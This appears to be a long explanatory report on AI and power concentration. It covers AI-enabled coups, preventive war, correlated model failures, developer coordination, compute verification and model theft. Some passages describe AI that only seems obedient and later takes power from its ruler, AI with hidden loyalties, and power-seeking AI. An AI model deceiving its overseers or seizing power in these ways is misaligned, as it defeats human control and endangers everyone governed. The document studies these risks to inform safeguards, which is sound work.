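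The AI used to carry out a coup could also be used to prevent its reversal. Surveillance would make it hard for opponents to organise, and a government that no longer needed its people's labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people could lose power gradually as institutions delegate more decisions to AI, with no dramatic event to warn them that they are losing the ability to change course.

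Davidson told AXRP that he would rank AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, behind a takeover by AI and ahead of terrorists with AI-designed diseases, though he said he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth. He reasoned that very few people want to kill everyone, while many want more power, and some of those will control advanced AI.

### Does it need science-fiction AI, and would that AI obey?

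Forethought agrees with the obvious objection that AI can't do this yet. All three of its risk factors require AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and AI that is openly or secretly loyal to one person is useful for a coup mainly once governments and armies have deployed it widely. Since then, AI has improved most at hacking, as the tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 showed. Robots that can replace infantry in large numbers are further off, and Davidson expects skill at political strategy to come later than skill at coding and mathematics, because political plans are much harder to grade automatically.

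So a fully automated coup next year is very unlikely. There is still reason to adopt safeguards now, because a president or chief executive is more likely to accept limits while still dependent on other people than after AI can replace them.

Another objection is that an AI that carries out a coup on a leader's orders is under human control, while many safety researchers worry about AI escaping that control. If they succeed in making AI controllable, they could even make coups easier, because no sensible ruler would give weapons to robots that might disobey. Davidson accepts this where everyone knows that the AI is unreliable, but he worries more about AI that only seems obedient. On his view, a ruler would trust such an AI, stage the coup, and later lose power to it, so a failure to control AI wouldn't prevent the coup.

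The objection does show that reliable control is not enough, because it also matters whom the AI obeys and whether it will refuse an illegal order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

### Making a coup harder

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into AI. It says independent auditors should look for such loyalties, with access to the models' internal workings and training data, and a company's security should hold even against its own chief executive. It also says governments should buy military AI from several providers and make sure that no one person can command enough machines to stage a coup. Forethought advises against merging developers into a single national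 project unless other dangers make that necessary.

Its advice on sharing depends on the type of capability:

| What the AI can do | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Design and build weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Find and exploit security flaws | At first, only those who protect critical systems, with others monitoring how they use it |
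| Develop new AI | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Plan and strategise | Usually the public, and otherwise all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |

For the most dangerous capabilities, the best number of holders is probably more than one but far fewer than everybody. If one group has a dangerous capability, giving it to five more that watch each other makes a coup much harder and helps terrorists very little. Giving it to everyone might make a coup slightly harder still, but would help terrorists a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread AI more broadly, distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

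Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It hopes that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government. That may be optimistic, since a government can refuse such terms, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Forethought's stronger argument is that many people who would take power if it were within easy reach would not spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. If that's right, even imperfect safeguards would prevent many coups.

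### Striking before it is too late

Concentration among countries could also lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that superintelligence could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might quickly invent weapons that no rival could match, and perhaps a way to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces.

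Its rivals could not safely rely on a promise that it would never use such an advantage. They might also have little time to decide, because AI that develops better AI could turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. So, the argument goes, they would try to sabotage the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

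Concentration provides both the motive and the targets for preventive war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier development takes place in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most developers have weak security against foreign spies, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Whether a state would actually attack depends on how it weighs the alternatives. Let p be the chance that it will be dominated if it does nothing, D the loss if that happens, W the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation, and s the chance that the attack prevents the domination. Attacking looks better than waiting when:

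p > W ÷ (s × D)

If an attack would harm a state a tenth as much as being dominated would, and would work half the time, the state should attack once p exceeds 20%. Covert sabotage might do only a hundredth as much harm, which would lower the threshold to 2%. But if an attack would probably start a nuclear war, W could be as large as D, and no value of p would justify it. Sabotage is therefore much more likely than open war, and the main danger is that a state begins with sabotage and underestimates the response. Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

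Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would make this kind of domination possible, because the leading state would have to be confident of surviving any retaliation. But they point out that a false belief is enough to cause a war. A rival would have to think that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to destroy other states. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, conditional on the ones before, p is 12.5%, below the 20% threshold in the example. If it becomes certain of the first two, p rises to 50%. Continued progress in AI could make a rival certain of those two even if American intentions did not change.

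Mistakes are also likely because AI capability is hard to measure. Governments can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but they can't judge how good a secret model is that way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, and that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which makes the danger less immediate.

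Critics have challenged several steps in the argument for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted whether either superpower could get a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated AI research could turn a lead of months into one too large to close. David Abecassis objected that this might happen within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that it would take months to years according to most projections. Both answers could be right, but only if AI progress is fast enough to make a lead decisive and slow enough for a rival to notice it, confirm it and act.

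Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, made another critique in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND researchers feared that states would attack too early on poor intelligence. They also argued that threats might not deter a determined rival, which would lose its project whether it gave up or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the danger of early attacks comes from the race itself, and that openly agreed limits, inspections and gradual escalation would reduce it. Their first claim seems right, and it supports the broader point that a large lead is dangerous whether or not anyone adopts their doctrine. But it doesn't show that encouraging states to prepare for sabotage would make them safer.

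Writers disagree enormously about how likely such a war is. Among those they cite, Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and others at the opposite extreme. The danger may not be limited to the two superpowers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. A nuclear-armed state left out of AI altogether could be more desperate than one a few months behind.

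Most of the proposed remedies try to change p or s. The United States could lower p by convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call restraint. This is difficult because presidents change, and because a promise made today may not bind a government that later becomes overwhelmingly powerful. But the rivals need only enough reassurance to bring them back under their threshold. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours restraint by both sides. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient, which lowers s because rivals gain less from attacking something that will recover quickly. Foreign inspectors could also lower p if they could confirm that a feared project did not exist, so wider oversight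 would help prevent a war without giving more countries frontier AI.

### When everyone relies on the same few models

Common failures can happen without an ambitious leader or a frightened rival. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some disruption lasted for days. The update crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but the disruption was severe because many of those computers belonged to organisations that run essential services.

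The fault did not involve AI models, but a few AI models could become just as widely used. They could also fail in a way that is harder to notice, by giving the same bad answer everywhere while appearing to work normally.

Using models from different companies protects against common failures less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this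 continues, better models could make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. A baseline of random guessing, for instance, treats all wrong answers as equally tempting. But students who have never met may fall for the same trick question, and some of the agreement between models probably also comes from the questions rather than from shared training data or suppliers. For someone who wants a backup, though, the cause matters less than the backup's tendency to fail at the same time.

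Copies of the same model offer even less protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of one model forecast the answers to 50 questions together. The correlation ρ between the errors of two copies was about 0.68 on average. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth:

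N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

With a million copies, the result would still be only about 1.5. The group of ten got 68% of the questions right, no better than the 70% a single copy got alone.

Even when a shared model is the best choice for each user, its widespread use can leave them worse off as a group. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that, for decisions such as hiring and lending, overall quality can fall when everyone switches to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any one of them used before.

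For catastrophic risk, the effect on the worst case matters more. Ten countries might use AI to protect their power grids from a major cyberattack. If they all use the best model, which fails 1% of the time, they have a 1% chance of losing all ten grids at once, or 0.1 grids on average. If they use ten independent models that each fail 2% of the time, they lose twice as many grids on average. But the chance that five or more fail together is less than one in a million, and a country that loses power can get help from its neighbours. Each country has a reason to buy the best model, although the group would be safer with variety. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that real models would fall between these extremes.

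A common failure would become catastrophic only if it hit services people need to survive, there was no manual backup, and repairs took too long. CrowdStrike's customers recovered because technicians knew how to restart the machines and most of the world still worked. An attacker could also trigger a shared flaw deliberately, when it would do the most harm. This is one way one danger can worsen another, since military machines designed by one company's AI could share weaknesses that let a single hacker seize many of them.

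Using AI to check AI is only a partial remedy, because the checker can make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A different kind of check, such as a simple program or a trained person, would be a better backup.

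### How experts rank the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see each other's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

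| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralisation came fourth by severity, but the top five are so close that their order means little. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% chose it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts also expected precautions to help less with it than with competition. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

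The 18% covers more than the risk of an AI-enabled coup. Its category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", also includes economic inequality, and the survey counted any financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The definition covered authoritarian lock-in too, but nobody can tell how much of the 18% the experts assigned to it. The number would surely be lower if a catastrophe had to involve mass death or a lasting loss of most people's political power.

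The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and people who specialise in a danger tend to rate it highly. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. They also found that the experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime, which have a record of past cases.

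## The argument for few developers: easier to coordinate, inspect and secure

AI-enabled coups and preventive wars become more likely when one developer gets far ahead. Other dangers grow with the number of developers, and many AI safety researchers worry more about those. They reason that a single careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe, that large groups find it hard to agree on limits, and that inspectors would have more to watch and thieves more places to steal from. Some of these arguments depend on how many companies train frontier models, others on how many factories make the chips or how many data centers house them.

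### The least careful developer

Suppose a few developers learn to build AI that can plan, can predict what gaining power would let it do, and outperforms the best people at work such as military strategy or persuasion. Unless someone prevents it, more and more others will learn to build it too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) pointed out that these newcomers will differ in their beliefs, motives and the laws that apply to them. Some will be overconfident that their system is safe, and some will care more about profit than about harm to strangers. Even if most are careful, a larger group is more likely to include a careless one.

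If each of n developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, each avoids one with probability 1 − p. If their failures are independent, they all avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the risk is about 14% for three developers, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty.

Independence here means that one developer's failure doesn't change the probability that the others will fail. Real developers' risks are correlated because they use similar methods, hire each other's staff and, as Carlsmith noted, all face the same difficulty of making AI safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this kind of AI is very hard to control, that each developer would then have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that there is otherwise no danger. Each developer's overall risk is still 5%, but the total risk cannot exceed 10%, however many developers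 there are.

| Number of developers | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if failures share this cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 10% |

Shared weaknesses reduce the value of extra checkers. They also reduce the danger of extra developers, because the new developers fail mostly in cases where someone else would have failed anyway. The truth probably lies between the two columns, since carelessness varies among developers more than technical difficulty does.

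The formula also gives every developer the same p. Three developers with a risk of 1% each and a fourth with a risk of 30% have a combined risk of 32%, nearly all of it from the fourth. Stopping the fourth would lower the total to 3%, while stopping one of the other three would lower it only to 31%. So this is mainly an argument for keeping out careless developers, and having few developers helps only if the careful ones remain. A single developer with a 50% risk is as dangerous as 13 or 14 with a 5% risk each.

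Carlsmith saw reasons to expect either outcome. Developers that spend the least on safety might improve their systems fastest and end up with the most powerful ones, but responsible developers might find it easier to attract money and talent. Competition may also raise p by making all developers hurry, though Carlsmith observed that drug companies compete to be first without an obvious collapse in safety, possibly because regulators and courts prevent it.

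For dangers that appear once AI passes a fixed level of ability, n is the number of actors who can get a good enough model. Having few frontier developers keeps n low only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, which has recently taken less than a year.

### Well-meaning people who act alone

The number of actors matters even when all of them want what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates how much good the step would do, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, most members will see that, but the one who most overestimates its value may still take it, and the result affects everyone.

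Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person will mistake the harm for a benefit about 16% of the time. The formula for the least careful developer then puts the chance that at least one person makes this mistake at 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

If ten developers had a dangerous AI model and nine held it back, the tenth could still publish the weights and make it available to everyone. Bostrom and colleagues gave a similar example involving the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

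*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the problem affects only people who fail to allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues had already worked out how to do so. Someone who finds that nobody else wants to act should treat this as evidence that they have made a mistake. In one version of their model, people should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 in a group of two, or more than 1 in a group of four. A majority vote among those able to act also works well. In the example above, three developers deciding separately would release the harmful model about 40% of the time, while ten obeying a majority vote would do so less than 1% of the time.

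A large group that decides by vote can be safer than a small group whose members decide separately. But the members would have to know about each other and accept a vote against release even when releasing would earn them billions. The people in the model are altruists, while companies have other motives.

Discouraging people from acting alone also carries a risk, because outsiders may learn about a dangerous AI project only from someone willing to leak. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Deferring to the group makes sense before releasing a model's weights, which nobody can take back, but much less sense when an employee wants to tell a regulator about a failed safety test.

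### Why small groups find it easier to agree

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to provide things that would benefit all their members. Each member bears the full cost of contributing but gets only a share of the benefit, and that share is usually larger in a small group. Suppose delaying a release for more testing costs a developer $2 billion and saves the whole industry $10 billion in expected damage, divided equally among the developers. With three developers, each gets back about $3.3 billion from its own delay, so it will delay without an agreement. With ten, it gets back only $1 billion and will need an agreement to make the delay worthwhile.

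*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) describes Thomas Schelling's point that as a group grows, each member gains less from its own restraint, while the temptation to abandon it stays the same. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, found that small groups could do so successfully, but also stressed clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated violations. Dasdan expects AI to be much harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons were, partly because the same systems have both civilian and military uses. Having few parties helps, but we shouldn't expect it to be enough.

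Opportunities for distrust grow faster than the group does. A group of n parties contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three parties form 3 pairs and ten form 45. If each pair has an independent 5% chance of a quarrel that wrecks the agreement, the agreement has a 14% chance of failing with three parties and a 90% chance with ten. An inspector whom everyone trusts would greatly improve these odds, because ten parties would then need ten good relationships with the inspector instead of 45 with each other.

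Economists have tested the effect of group size in experiments where volunteers play competing firms. In a common version, each firm chooses how much to produce. The firms all earn more if everyone holds back, but each can gain by producing a little extra. This resembles the position of AI developers who would all prefer a slower pace but don't want to be the only one to slow down. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) found some collusion between two firms. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as firms that each pursue their own profit, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reviewed such experiments and added two new ones with 368 participants. Together, they showed that collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

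Other experiments suggest that the number of firms doesn't by itself determine whether they collude. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that the number had no direct effect on collusion once the experimenters held the incentives to collude constant. Larger groups may collude less mainly because each member has more to gain by cheating. If so, penalties for cheating could offset the effect of group size.

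Talking also helps competitors coordinate. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, let some groups talk before setting prices. Talking raised profits regardless of the number of firms, and medium-sized groups gained the most. If AI developers behave similarly, the two leading countries might manage some restraint just by observing each other, but the leading companies are too numerous for that and would have to talk.

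### Cartels and captured rules

In these experiments, success means that the firms make more money at their customers' expense. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on to prevent this. A group of AI developers small enough to agree on safety could also agree to keep prices high.

Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American antitrust law could also deter useful cooperation. If the leading developers agreed to pause after a dangerous test result, or agreed on who would work on what, a court might see competitors restricting their output or dividing up the market. Even sharing details of an unreleased model could be a problem, because competitors aren't supposed to exchange sensitive commercial information. Fear of a lawsuit may stop developers from cooperating even if they would win. In 2024 Anthropic asked American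 regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

The law is probably a smaller obstacle to joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, than to a joint pause. A pause could do more for safety, but it also looks much more like a cartel. Felstead wants Congress to consider legal protection for specific kinds of cooperation, similar to existing laws on joint research and information sharing, and wants regulators to publish guidance. A government could also order a pause, so that the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal.

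The companies might then try to influence the law. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Frontier developers are well placed to do this, since they largely design the tests of their own models and employ many of the people who understand them. They might, for instance, support a rule requiring $50 million of testing for every new model, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford but which could bankrupt a start-up.

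One way to judge whether a safety agreement is really a cartel is to look at whom it restrains. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). That threshold puts most of the burden on large developers and spares most newcomers. A rule that kept newcomers out and let the leaders carry on as before would be far more suspicious. Outsiders can make this judgement only if they can see the terms and check compliance, so having few developers is much less worrying when many people oversee them.

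### What inspectors would check

Ordinary regulation would be easier with few frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that the US government approve such models before developers train or deploy them, much as it approves new types of aircraft. The report considered this practical partly because there would be few models to examine. A regulator with fifty skilled examiners could assign ten to each of five models, but would have only about one for every two of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

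A rival country is harder to check because its government may help to conceal a violation. Most proposals for this kind of verification focus on compute, which is much easier to track than software and ideas. Ansari explains that outsiders can detect the power and buildings that large training runs need, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count the operations a training run uses.

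Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors would need to follow new chips from the factory to a known data centre, check that known data centres obey the rules, and find any hidden ones.

Tracking new chips is feasible today because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every chip, and in the worst case governments could halt production. This part of the argument holds even with many developers, as long as there are few chip makers. If fifty companies trained frontier models on chips from the same factories, inspectors could track the chips almost as well, although they would have more data centres to visit.

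The same system would give its members a powerful way to exclude everyone else. Under the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would normally block exports of chips and chip-making equipment outside the monitored group, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. A country that stayed outside would fall further behind every year. Excluding countries would be much easier to defend if any country could join by accepting inspections than if the founders could turn applicants away.

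At known data centres, inspectors would try to learn what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies at first on inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Where these can't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch off the chips, and inspectors would check that they stay off. This would be effective, but it would idle chips that could be serving hospitals and businesses.

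Researchers hope to replace such crude methods with technical ones. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes attaching network taps to existing data centres. The owner declares what the chips have been computing, and the taps record data that the declaration must match. Each side then repeats some of the work on computers that it trusts, and they compare the results. If an owner declared ordinary customer requests but had trained a new model, the repeated work should not match the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for the connection between a data centre and the outside world, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

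Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that methods relying on people are closest to being ready. Staff could report violations or answer inspectors' questions, and intelligence agencies could look for violations on their own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, which arms inspectors have already done at missile sites. The methods that would give rival states the most confidence are the furthest from completion:

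| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Little preparation needed, but a violator may have loyal staff or good liars |
| Joint guards and cameras at data centre entrances | Less than two years away |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Available now, but they don't cover companies that run their own chips |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | 95% accurate in cooperative tests, with no systematic trial against deliberate disguise |
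| Network taps and repeated computation | Designs, with much testing still to do |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to become widespread |

Meters inside chips would therefore take between five and a half and eight years. Ansari warns that this is about as long as chip production may stay concentrated enough for such controls to work.

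Governments could start with simpler checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on chips that the United States already sells abroad. Inspectors could ask for a video tour of a data centre, or tell a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. A buyer who had secretly resold them would struggle to return them. These checks would help enforce export rules now and reveal weaknesses in the methods before a treaty depended on them.

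Verification can itself concentrate power. An agency that could inspect every large data centre would hold extremely valuable secrets, and one that could also switch off the chips might be an attractive target for anyone planning a coup. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Hidden data centres and cheaper training

Inspectors may not know about every data centre, and small ones are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They relied on one study, in which a program searching satellite images identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Large data centres have conspicuous cooling towers, but one with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and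 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is enough for several large secret projects. They also conclude that a determined state might be able to hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

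This is uncomfortably close to the scale of a frontier training run, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Inspectors could therefore make a large secret project risky and expensive, but they couldn't yet rule one out.

Their task gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is g, a model that takes N chips to train today will take this many after t years:

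N ÷ gᵗ

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slow rate, it would take 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four. At the fast rate, it would take 10,000 after less than seven months and 1,000 after just over a year. Below 10,000, satellites can no longer reliably find the data centre. Even at the slow rate, the number of chips would fall below that level before meters inside chips became widespread.

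Chinese companies have already shown that efficiency can partly make up for having less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM models have stayed within about seven months of the frontier in cybersecurity.

These figures describe how quickly others can reproduce a given capability. The next frontier model may still need an enormous data centre, because the leaders use efficiency gains to build better models as well as cheaper ones. Compute inspections are therefore better suited to slowing frontier development than to preventing others from reproducing an existing capability for long.

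Developers could also spread training over many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company that links several of its data centres and volunteers who pool their chips over the internet. The company would be fairly easy to detect. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the linked sites would each use a few hundred megawatts, far above the minimum that satellites can detect. Volunteers would be much harder to find, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4.

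Governments could respond by lowering the size at which a group of chips needs monitoring, though the draft treaty would already monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett thinks they would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back development for more than a few months. Each step would affect more people, and more of them would have legitimate reasons to object. Verification is cheap and unobtrusive only while dangerous training needs many chips, so supporters of verification want governments to begin soon.

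### Protecting models from theft

A trained model is a file that a thief can copy. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and a portable drive can hold that much. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a thief could run a copy on a few. Even if the thief promised to delete the model, nobody could verify that every copy was gone. The formula for the least careful developer would then include the thief and anyone who received a copy.

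Fewer developers would mean fewer security systems that could fail, and each developer could afford better protection. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which Western countries merge all their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. A single project would probably get the best security the US government can provide. But it would also be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

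Suppose that three developers each have an independent 5% chance of having their model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 14%. If the three merged and this doubled the remaining developer's chance of theft, the overall risk would fall to 10%, but if it tripled that chance, the risk would rise to 15%. Forethought couldn't tell whether having fewer targets would matter more than the added danger to the one that remained. It thought that a merger would probably make theft harder, but would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill to attack a well-defended project and a strong motive.

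Better security could also achieve much of this without a merger. If the government required a standard that cut each developer's yearly risk from 5% to 1%, the combined risk for five developers would be 4.9%, about the same as for one developer without the standard. In Forethought's view, companies might accept strict requirements because so much money is at stake. It tentatively concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

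## The argument for spreading the capability itself

If a single Western AI project would concentrate too much power, an obvious alternative is to let as many people as possible have powerful AI of their own. People who favour this agree with many at the UN that a handful of companies shouldn't control AI. Inclusion-first governance would give every country a voice in common rules, and the United Nations panel accordingly stressed each state's capacity to "shape, evaluate and deploy AI". Supporters of spreading the capability instead want people to hold the models themselves. Many are wary of regulators, especially global ones, because an authority that decides who may have AI would also be very powerful.

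In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only if a few people at a few companies let them. A UN body that controlled access would be one more organization whose permission scientists needed.

### OpenAI's first plan and an early objection

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had similar ideas when they founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that, given a choice between many AIs and a small number, "probably many is good". Altman compared AI to human society, in which most people are good and can together contain the few who aren't. He argued that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or a bad actor got hold of it.

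Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it's safe, and Dr. Amoral, who works faster because he doesn't bother. Dr. Good can win only by attracting the best researchers and getting far enough ahead to have time for testing. If he publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so AI development moves as fast as the most careless person in the world is willing to go.

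Alexander thought openness made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. If AI went from as intelligent as a cow to far more intelligent than any human within a month, its many owners would have no time to form a balance of power. He also considered a monopoly on AI much less bad than extinction, partly because a government would notice a company that was becoming its rival, though this offers little reassurance if the government itself is seizing power.

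OpenAI's leaders came to share some of these doubts. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an early message that it would make sense to "start being less open" as the laboratory got closer to building AI (reproduced in Willison, 2024). OpenAI later did not release the weights of its leading models. Altman came to doubt that decision too, saying in 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

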